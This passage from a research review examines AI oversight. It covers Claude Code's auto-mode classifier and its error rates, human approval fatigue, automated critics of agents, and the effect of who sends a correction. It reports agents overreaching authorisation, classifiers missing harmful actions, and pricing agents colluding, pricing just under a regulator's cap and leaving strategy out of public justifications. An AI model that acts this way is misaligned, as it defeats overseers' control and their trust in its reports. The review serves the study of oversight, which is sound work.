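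The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first version) with a long fixed prompt. It first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs, scanning for credentials and pushing code straight to a shared main branch. It then checks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and finally for the user's authorisation. Its instructions are to judge an action by its effects, not its wording, so a script the agent has just written counts as part of the command that runs it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as permission.

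The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, and it also withholds the results of tool calls because attackers plant instructions in web pages and files, a technique called prompt injection. Without those results, the classifier cannot tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or invented it. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

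When an agent gives part of its work to a second agent, the instruction looks to the second agent like a request from a user, so the classifier does an extra check of the instruction at the handover. When the work comes back, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did, but by then it can only add a warning.

Claude Code hands approval back to the user after the classifier has refused too many of the agent's actions. The requests the user then sees are probably riskier than average, and if the August test is any guide, the user will approve most of them.

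### How often the classifier errs

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary calls, and it missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% figure is much less certain than the 5.7% figure because it is based on nine misses, each of which adds about two percentage points. Estimating it to within five points either side would take about 220 real cases. These accumulate slowly, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work and a person or a system has to notice.

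The 52 cases are also a biased sample, because they come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. In every case where an employee refused, a person had already caught the problem, and actions that everyone overlooked are missing. The set therefore favours human reviewers, much as the planted commands favour the classifier. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a regression for someone who approves every action carefully. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended running the feature in isolated environments.

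The first independent evaluation produced much worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 server-administration tasks in which the user's intent was clear but the target, the reach or the risk of the action was not. Agents working on these tasks took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Part of the reason is that the classifier does not review edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

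The system blocked about 30% of the harmful actions and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block gave no information about whether an action was harmful. This matches the random switch in the off-switch game, which gives an agent no reason to wait. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload from Anthropic's and does not contradict Anthropic's findings, which seems right. They deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and tested the system in April, before Anthropic made the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. They did not have people review the same actions, and people might have done no better.

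### Why people approve what they should stop

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That alone does not show carelessness, because almost all requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how they review and suggests that they push back when they can understand what they're being asked.

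It is often hard to tell from a command alone what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. If the agent wrote the script, a classifier that has the agent's earlier tool calls can read its contents, while the user sees only the command.

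By June 2026, half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. Many users had stopped reviewing actions altogether, so for them the practical alternative to an AI reviewer was often no reviewer.

Showing people more about an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, even though the interface listed every step. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed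 it, but the cart held two. In the second study, participants judged the agent's answers using three kinds of summary, and found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process.

The third study tested a new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than those who missed one with the old interface. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier to avoid this kind of persuasion, but a person reading a step-by-step account is still exposed to it. With 12 people per study, only large effects could be detected, so the new interface may have improved accuracy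 slightly.

Repetition seems to weaken people's scrutiny of finished code as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the most experience than in the tenth where they had the least, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. The reviewers also wrote fewer line-by-line comments. Better agents are an unlikely cause, because the rise followed each reviewer's experience and not the calendar. But the reviewers might have learned that the agents' code was good, and the approval rate doesn't show whether the approved code contained more mistakes.

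In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A permission system that learns from past approvals may therefore mistake a tired person's habit for a preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. They may be watching the direction of the work more than the individual commands.

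### Attention as a limited resource

If each request uses up some of a person's attention, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a harmful action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A modelled reviewer who can handle 25 requests before tiring catches every harmful action up to the 25th request. The catch rate then falls to half by the 50th request and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan combined this model with the risk scores that an AI guard gave to 125 deliberately difficult actions. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. A reviewer with twice the capacity did best when sent the riskiest 72%.

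An attacker can exploit the same weakness by surrounding one harmful request with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the success rate at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and that curve starts with a reviewer who makes no mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the planted commands early on. Rationing their attention would therefore have raised their rate from about 5% to 17%, a worthwhile gain, but they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands. The case for rationing a person's attention is much stronger if they review well when alert.

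In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agent products make such reviewers rarer. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automatic system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Their remedies include deliberate pauses in the interface, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers. From this point of view, Anthropic tested a purpose-built classifier against the least supported form of human review. The result is a fair guide for companies whose users work that way, but it doesn't show how a trained and rotated team would compare.

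### When an AI flags and a person decides

In a preregistered study with no corporate sponsor, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

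People who decided on every action without help blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. For another group, Claude Sonnet 5 screened the actions first and flagged ten for the person to decide on, including all seven overreaching actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the first group. If every flagged action had been blocked automatically, no harmful action would have gone through, but the assistant would have failed to do three of the eleven things it was asked to do.

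It is debatable whether the participants were wrong. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, and 88% of the people who reviewed everything let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would not mind that. The model correctly flagged actions that nobody had requested, while the participants seem to have decided whether they objected to them. Tong's distinction between knowing consequences and knowing preferences applies here, since only the participants knew their own preferences.

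A third group could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of overreach, the least of the three groups.

The people in this study did far better than Anthropic's testers. They saw each action described in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient stated, and they answered at most 18 prompts. Both conditions probably helped, but the participants and the actions also differed between the studies, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

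| Test | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions people missed | Harmful actions AI missed | Harmless actions AI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | 86% | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overreaching actions | Not tested | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Not tested | 5.7% | As above |
| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | Not tested | 81%, or 70% of those it reviewed | 32% of those it reviewed |
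| Yan | 18 everyday actions | 40% | None of 7 | 3 of 11 |

### A task on which people did better

An agent doing research might propose a project that would waste months. Such a proposal contains no dangerous command to look for, so the overseer has to judge whether the project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

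The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, did so 60% of the time, and the weakest did so about 41% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time.

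The 77% is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from two researchers who had not discussed it with the first one, then checked which proposal had the higher score. Among the 50 pairs that could be decided by one other researcher's scores, agreement was 83%.

The design favours people because it keeps only cases about which a person felt sure and treats that person's preference as the right answer. If researchers shared a mistake, a reviewer who also made it would be scored as correct, and no one knows which projects would have succeeded. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so one person reading quickly might have little advantage over a model. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that both sides had too little to work with, since the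 researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of 24 human experts to read about the problem for 4 to 16 hours before starting *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how efficiently a model's own experiments reach an expert's score. Fable 5's score on *TASTE* is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. In the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models tended to favour the more direct answer, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right. Claude Code's classifier makes a similar mistake when it treats "clean up the PR" as permission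 to overwrite shared history. In both cases, the model matches the request literally instead of judging whether the person would want the result.

An AI reviewer can also be too lenient from the start. *rTaste* (2026) cites a study by Ho and colleagues in which language models were strongly biased towards approving research proposals when judging whether they were sound. A person who becomes lenient after 50 prompts may recover after a break, but a break would not change a model's bias.

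### Which decisions favour which overseer

An AI reviewer is a better choice than a human when the danger is visible in the action itself, as with planted commands and data leaks, and there are too many actions for anyone to read. In these cases, a person who has already approved dozens of routine requests adds little to the review.

When the decision depends on what the user wants, a model can notice that nobody asked for the action, but only the user can say whether they want it. Yan's results suggest that users should be asked this rarely, in terms of the action's consequences, and that they will often accept actions they didn't ask for. A company that wants to prevent this has to forbid those actions outright, and will lose some work that users wanted.

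No experiment yet favours humans or AI when the request leaves the target or the risk unclear. Ji and colleagues found the classifier no better than chance on such tasks, and nobody has given the same tasks to careful engineers. Experienced people who talk to each other do modestly better than the models Baig and colleagues tested on questions with no checkable answer, such as which research to pursue.

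Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice relies on the reviewer reading each command slowly and knowing the system it will affect, and the August study didn't test reviewers like that.

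## Experiments on how agents perform after an AI corrects them

Stepping in to correct an agent can make things worse, even when the overseer is right that the agent is in trouble. The agent may fix the mistake, but it may also abandon work that was going well or repeat the mistake. Researchers measure the effect by comparing how many tasks the same agent completes with and without an overseer. Most of these experiments use an AI system or a fixed rule as the overseer and don't compare it with human overseers. Separate experiments test whether an agent responds differently depending on who it thinks sent the correction.

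### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a *critic*, a model that watches a target agent, predicts whether it is about to fail, and triggers a correction if so. They trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) as the critic on 7,636 steps from recorded agent runs, labelling each step by whether the whole run had succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, which means it gave a randomly chosen step from a failing run a higher risk than one from a successful run 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

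In the live test, the critic judged each of the agent's actions and intervened when it put the chance of failure above 60%. In the *rollback* version, the software undid the action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the *append* version, the software left the action in place and added a message saying that the critic predicted failure and asking the agent to reconsider. The agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants by running each version with and without calibration, which brings the critic's stated probabilities closer to how often failure really happens.

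The experiments used target agents built on three models and tasks from three sets. HotPotQA has questions that require combining facts from several documents, GAIA has research tasks that need web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld has simulated household chores. The critic had been trained on other tasks from HotPotQA and GAIA, but on none from ALFWorld.

| Tasks | Target agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic (range over four variants) |
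|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

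No variant beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost 26 to 29 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 points on GAIA. Because GAIA had only 30 tasks, the smaller losses on it could be due to chance, but MiniMax's were too large for that.

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents fail most of the time. At best, it raised Qwen's success rate by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. A gain that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time, but it was the best of four variants and smaller than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect. Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence that the critic helped, but not as evidence of how much.

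Without calibration, the critic interrupted MiniMax 2.8 times per task and GLM 2.5 times. With rollback, MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA and GLM lost none. The frequency of interruptions alone does not explain MiniMax's larger loss.

### When correction pays

Whether a critic helps depends on how many failing runs it rescues and how many succeeding runs it spoils. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. The *recovery rate* r is the share of those failing runs that succeed once the critic is switched on, and the *disruption rate* d is the share of succeeding runs that fail once it is on. Then

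change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The first term counts rescued runs and the second counts spoiled ones. The change is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > d/(r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic, to measure the share of failing runs it rescues (r) and the share of successful runs it spoils (d). In their own pilot, with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the critic should help only if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of tasks without it. Qwen failed 89% of the tasks, so out of every 100, the critic would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and spoil about 6.2 of the 11 successes, a gain of about 4.5 points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 40%, it would rescue 4.8 runs and spoil 33.6, a loss of about 29 points.

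The pilot's estimate of d rests on very few successes. The published figures are consistent with 150 runs (each task three times), of which 16 succeeded without the critic and 9 of those 16 failed with it. If so, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 33% to 77%, and that uncertainty alone moves the threshold between about 73% and 87%. The pilot correctly predicted that the critic would help but overestimated the gain. On all 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 94% of the time without the critic. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d predict a gain of 8 percentage points, but the best variant gained 2.8.

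The formula can't be wrong, because it only counts outcomes, but it is useful for prediction only if r and d stay the same from the pilot to the real work. Vasudev and colleagues published r and d for each agent, pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA. The table below applies those rates to HotPotQA.

| Target agent | r | d | Threshold d/(r + d) | Failure rate on HotPotQA | Change the formula predicts | Change measured |
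|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 37% | 30% | −3 points | 0 to −4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% | 43% | −5 points | −2 to −7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 75% | 36% | −18 points | −26 to −29 |

The predictions have the right sign and order, though MiniMax did considerably worse than its rates imply. Vasudev and colleagues also report a disruption-to-recovery ratio of 7.3 to 1 for MiniMax, but their published counts give about 3 to 1 (35% over 12%). On GAIA, the pooled rates predict the wrong direction for GLM. It failed 66% of those tasks, well above its 37% threshold, so the formula predicts a gain of 11 points, but GLM lost 3 to 11 points. A company would therefore need to run a pilot on its own kind of task, as Vasudev and colleagues advise.

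Some of the recovery and disruption that the formula counts is probably luck, since an agent can fail a task on one run and succeed on the next without a critic. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that picking the better of two unassisted runs would raise Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, which implies that about a quarter of its failures would have become successes on a second try. These chance differences occur in both directions and cancel out of the overall change, so they don't bias the estimate of whether the critic helped. But they do make r and d overstate how often the critic rescued or spoiled a run.

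### Why a better critic adds little

A perfect critic would intervene only on runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling on HotPotQA by applying rollback only to runs that had failed without it. Qwen gained 7.7 points, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 4.0. Qwen fails 43% of these tasks, so even with perfectly aimed corrections, its second attempt succeeded on only about 18% of the tasks it had failed.

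Vasudev and colleagues also tried to build a better critic, but none of their attempts beat the small one's AUROC of 0.936. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in the same way reached 0.905, and the best of three other set-ups reached 0.927. They think the training data limited performance, since it came from only two sets of tasks.

The small critic's accuracy helped surprisingly little in use. With Qwen on HotPotQA, its interventions lowered the success rate from 57% to 51%, while random interruptions at the same frequency lowered it to 49%. A simple rule that never intervened before the sixth step did better than either, at 53%. Raising or lowering the critic's 60% trigger still left Qwen at least 3 points below its original success rate.

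Vasudev and colleagues conclude from this that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to correction. That holds for gains but is too strong for losses. A perfect critic would have turned MiniMax's 26-point loss into a 4-point gain just by leaving good runs alone, but the critic they used often interrupted good runs. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen solved 58 unaided, yet the critic intervened three or more times on 78. At least 36 of those 78 must therefore have been tasks that Qwen could solve, a false-stop rate of 62% or more. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 doesn't rule this out, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how often it intervenes at a given threshold. But a critic that ranked live runs that well should have easily beaten random interruption, and this one didn't, so it probably judged live runs less well than recorded ones.

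One likely reason is that the training labels marked every step in a failing run as a failure, including the sensible steps. The critic could therefore learn to recognise a hard question without learning which action had gone wrong.

When an agent can safely attempt a task twice, choosing between two finished attempts could improve results more than interrupting one. With a perfect judge, picking the better of two complete runs would have raised success by 11 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 7 for GLM. Real judges make mistakes, so the actual gains would be smaller. A second attempt also doubles the cost of running the agent, and it isn't an option once the first has sent an email or deleted a database.

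### What the correction does to the agent

In every HotPotQA run that the critic spoiled, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Qwen immediately and correctly answered "gweilo", but after three interventions it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead. In another run, Qwen correctly named the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic intervened. Qwen then started a search, which triggered another intervention, and Qwen ran out of steps without submitting an answer. MiniMax often failed this way, giving no answer on 46.1% of HotPotQA tasks with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it.

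The same pressure sometimes helps. When Qwen guessed wrongly which of two singers had released more solo albums, three interventions pushed it to look up the answer, and it then answered correctly. An agent that is told it may be wrong does more research, which helps only if its first answer was wrong.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding interventions in the first two steps, which recovered 2 to 3 points in the tasks where agents usually succeed. But on ALFWorld, a rule that allowed only late interventions eliminated Qwen's gain. Qwen scored 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with append, compared with 5.8% with no critic.

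Tailoring the warning to the task did not reliably help either. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the stock warning with a short explanation that the agent's own model wrote about the task and the action in question. Qwen's success rate with the appended message rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it achieved alone. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Part of the explanation may be how a language model uses its own transcript. When a tool call fails, the harness usually adds the failed call and the error message to the text the model reads next, on the assumption that the model will then try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model had four possible calls to choose from, and the average probability of the failing call rose from 0.06 before the transcript recorded its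 failure to 0.54 afterward.

To find the cause, Gumaan compared three versions of the transcript: one without the failed call, one with the call followed by a neutral "Call recorded.", and one with the call followed by the error message. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the call's presence, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the error message. The call's presence accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to copy text already in their context, and in these small models that tendency had a larger effect than the error message.

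Changing the length of the error messages made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the failed call with a brief description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 office tasks.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure exactly | Tasks solved |
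|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error (the usual practice) | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Kept everything but blocked the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition because it returned the model to the same situation that had produced the mistake. The model always chose its most probable next word, so it made the same choice again. A model that picked words with some randomness would repeat itself less. None of the methods that cut repetition increased the share of tasks solved. The instruction not to repeat raised that share by 17 percentage points without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. There were only 24 tasks, so each one accounts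 for about 4 points.

These results are relevant to both of Vasudev and colleagues' methods. A warning that leaves the doubtful action in the transcript can lead the model to copy it, and a silent rollback adds nothing to the transcript that would change the model's next choice. The results may also apply to a veto that returns the refused command to the agent with a reason. But the models tested were tiny compared with those in commercial coding agents, and within each model family the larger model showed a weaker effect. Gumaan argues against extending the trend to models a hundred times larger, which would be guesswork.

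### Errors that agents fix by themselves

Even when an overseer correctly detects an error, it may be better not to intervene if the agent is about to notice the mistake itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs without any overseer. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. Of 1,403 errors, the agents fixed 725 on their own. For example, an agent might type an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, notice a step later, and go back.

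Agents fixed 55% of their errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. The median repair came two steps after the error in desktop tasks and three steps after it in web tasks, though one took 78 steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66%. If this trend continues, critics will have fewer failures to prevent and more successful runs to disrupt, so a critic that improves one model's performance may worsen its successor's.

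Fixing errors matters for the final result, but not in proportion to how many are fixed. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none. The difference could be partly because easy tasks produce errors that are easy to fix.

Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. The system identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that would go unfixed, depending on the model, and about 70% of the errors it flagged did go unfixed. They did not use these predictions to intervene, so nobody knows whether doing so would raise success rates. An overseer could also wait two or three steps to see whether the agent fixes the error itself. That is reasonable for a mistyped airport code, but an irreversible action needs a decision before it runs.

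### A supervisor that cut costs

SupervisorAgent, the system in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, has a better record than the critic. It runs on GAIA with agents built in smolagents, the framework Vasudev and colleagues used. Simple rules trigger it when there is an explicit error, repetitive behaviour such as paging through a website one screen at a time, or a tool result long enough to overwhelm the agent. A language model then decides how to respond. It can add a hint, clean up the tool's output, let the agent continue, or send a second agent to check a fact.

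When GPT-4.1 played both the agents and the supervisor, the average number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) processed per task fell by 30%, from about 528,000 to 371,000. The success rate stayed at 50.91%. Judging by the success rates at each difficulty level, the agents solved two more of the hardest tasks and two fewer of the middle level. In one example, the supervisor told an agent to stop paging through a blog and use a search tool, which reduced the steps by 43% and the tokens by more than 70%.

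The unchanged success rate could mean that the supervisor had no effect on outcomes, or that it rescued as many runs as it spoiled. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* reports overall success and cost, which can't distinguish the two. Still, cutting cost by almost a third without lowering the success rate is useful, and the critic lowered every agent's score on GAIA. The supervisor reacts to visible trouble instead of a predicted failure, can decide to do nothing, and gives hints the agent can use. Any of these could explain its better result, as could the choice of GPT-4.1, since Vasudev and colleagues found that the target model makes a large difference.

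### Agents that comply in their own way

In the experiments so far, the agents and their overseers shared the goal of finishing a task, but pricing agents sometimes pursue an outcome the overseer is there to prevent. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language-model agents quickly arrive at *supracompetitive* prices, which are higher than competing sellers would settle on, even when their instructions are harmless. The agents do this partly because they avoid starting price wars.

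In *Oversight is Not Compliance* (ICML 2026), Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight in a simulated market with two sellers. The overseer either logged prices without interfering, asked once for a revised price, or vetoed the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded most to the request for revision, which moved its prices past the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three.

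Anto and Vazquez attribute the differences to how each model treated the overseer's price cap in its private notes. DeepSeek saw the cap as a target to exceed, and Claude described the lower price as something it had discovered about the market. GPT-5.4 mini priced just under the cap. This defeats the rule's purpose, but a veto can't stop it because no single price breaks the rule.

The experiments also tested whether an auditor could tell which response an agent had adopted. Each agent produced private notes, a public justification and a yes-or-no disclosure about its strategy. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that was in the notes, and some notes did not reveal the strategy either. The disclosure was the most reliable of the three, though none was reliable for every model. An overseer that relies on the agent's explanation could therefore conclude that a correction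 worked when it didn't.

Anto and Vazquez's abstract calls the overseer in this experiment "the regulator" but does not say whether it was a person, a language model or a fixed rule, though a fixed rule would be enough to enforce a price cap. The abstract mentions no comparison with human regulators. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests three "regulators" that are not overseers in the usual sense: an addition to the agents' instructions, a financial penalty for persistently high prices, and a new seller who enters the market. The agents facing the penalty never learn its formula and see only that their profits have fallen. This kind of intervention changes which prices are profitable instead of forbidding any, so an agent gains nothing by pricing just under a cap.

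### Corrections from people

None of the experiments described so far measured how well agents perform after a person corrects them. The closest experiment is in *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), where people and language models corrected the same "student", a 7-billion-parameter model that solved problems step by step. The corrector saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

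In the part with AI correctors only, four much stronger models corrected the student on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Of all their interventions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. These are shares of all interventions, so they are not r and d, but they can be used to estimate them. The student got 43% of the problems right on its own, and the correctors intervened on 90% of them. If they interrupted good and bad attempts about equally often, r was roughly 45% and d roughly 13%. The threshold would then be about 22%, far below the student's failure rate of 57%.

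Those rates are much better than the critic's, probably because the correctors knew more than the student and often told it the answer. The critic was smaller than the agents it watched and could only tell them to think again. A correction seems to help most when it contains information that the agent lacks. The off-switch models also assume that an overseer's decisions contain such information. On the debugging problems, the student did better when it had to answer straight after the correction than when it could go on reasoning. After seeing the corrections, the student did no better on new problems that needed the same skill.

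To compare the models with people, Teo and colleagues recruited 50 participants, who each corrected the student on six brain teasers. The 25 who saw the reasoning unfold intervened on 74% of attempts, and the models on 94%. On average, people intervened about three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and models about a quarter. When the student was heading for the right answer, people interrupted 37% of the time and models 72%. Models also gave away the full solution more often, in 14% of their messages compared with 5% of people's.

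An overseer can spoil a run only by interrupting it, so the people's restraint on good attempts should limit their disruption rate. They also tended to wait past the early steps, where Vasudev and colleagues found all the damage on HotPotQA. But people made little use of better information. A second group of 25 read the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right before deciding whether to interrupt, and they still interrupted 40% of the correct attempts, sometimes only to praise the student. The models, given the same information, interrupted none of the correct attempts.

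This comparison covers when and how people intervene, but not how often the student succeeded after a person's correction. There appear to be no published recovery and disruption rates for human corrections of AI agents. The formula would apply unchanged to human corrections, and a person who can see what the agent has missed might have a far higher r than the critic. But agents on desktop tasks fixed just over half of their errors without help, often within a few steps, so a person who responded slowly would sometimes be correcting a mistake the agent had already fixed.

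## Experiments on whether the source of a correction matters

An agent can usually tell who sent a correction only from the text around it. Researchers can test whether the source matters by sending the same message under different names and comparing what the agent does next. Most of them deliberately send wrong corrections, because an agent might accept a good one on its merits. If it gives up a right answer for a wrong one, it is following the message.

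In the off-switch models, the sender's identity should matter only if it changes the agent's estimate of how reliable the overseer is. The experiments fit this fairly well. Signs of expertise or official standing change agents' answers a lot, while the labels "human" and "AI" alone change them a little, and not always in the same direction.

### The same guess from the user and from the agent itself

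A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant's turns are the model's own earlier words. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used these markers to vary the source of a wrong answer. They first had a model answer hard research questions from memory and recorded a wrong answer. They then gave the model the same question and a search tool, with the wrong answer already in the conversation as a tentative guess, in either the user's turn or the assistant's. Agents gave that answer as their final answer in 171 of 708 cases (24.2%) when it was in the user's turn, and in 103 (14.5%) when it was in their own.

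Agents may give a user's word more weight than their own, but the gap depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, with 300 cases each, together gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time after the user's guess and 14.7% after their own. The other 108 cases came from gpt-oss and Gemma. By subtraction, those two gave the user's wrong answer about 45% of the time and their own about 14%, so they account for half of the overall gap with only 15% of the cases.

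The wording also differed. The user wrote "My own guess is" followed by the answer, while the assistant's version began "My best guess without searching is", which may remind the agent that searching could find a better answer. When Pagadala and colleagues put the assistant's exact sentence into the user's turn, the gap was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 6. Qwen3.5 followed the user 7 points more often and Nemotron 7 points less often, but with 100 questions per model, either difference could be due to chance.

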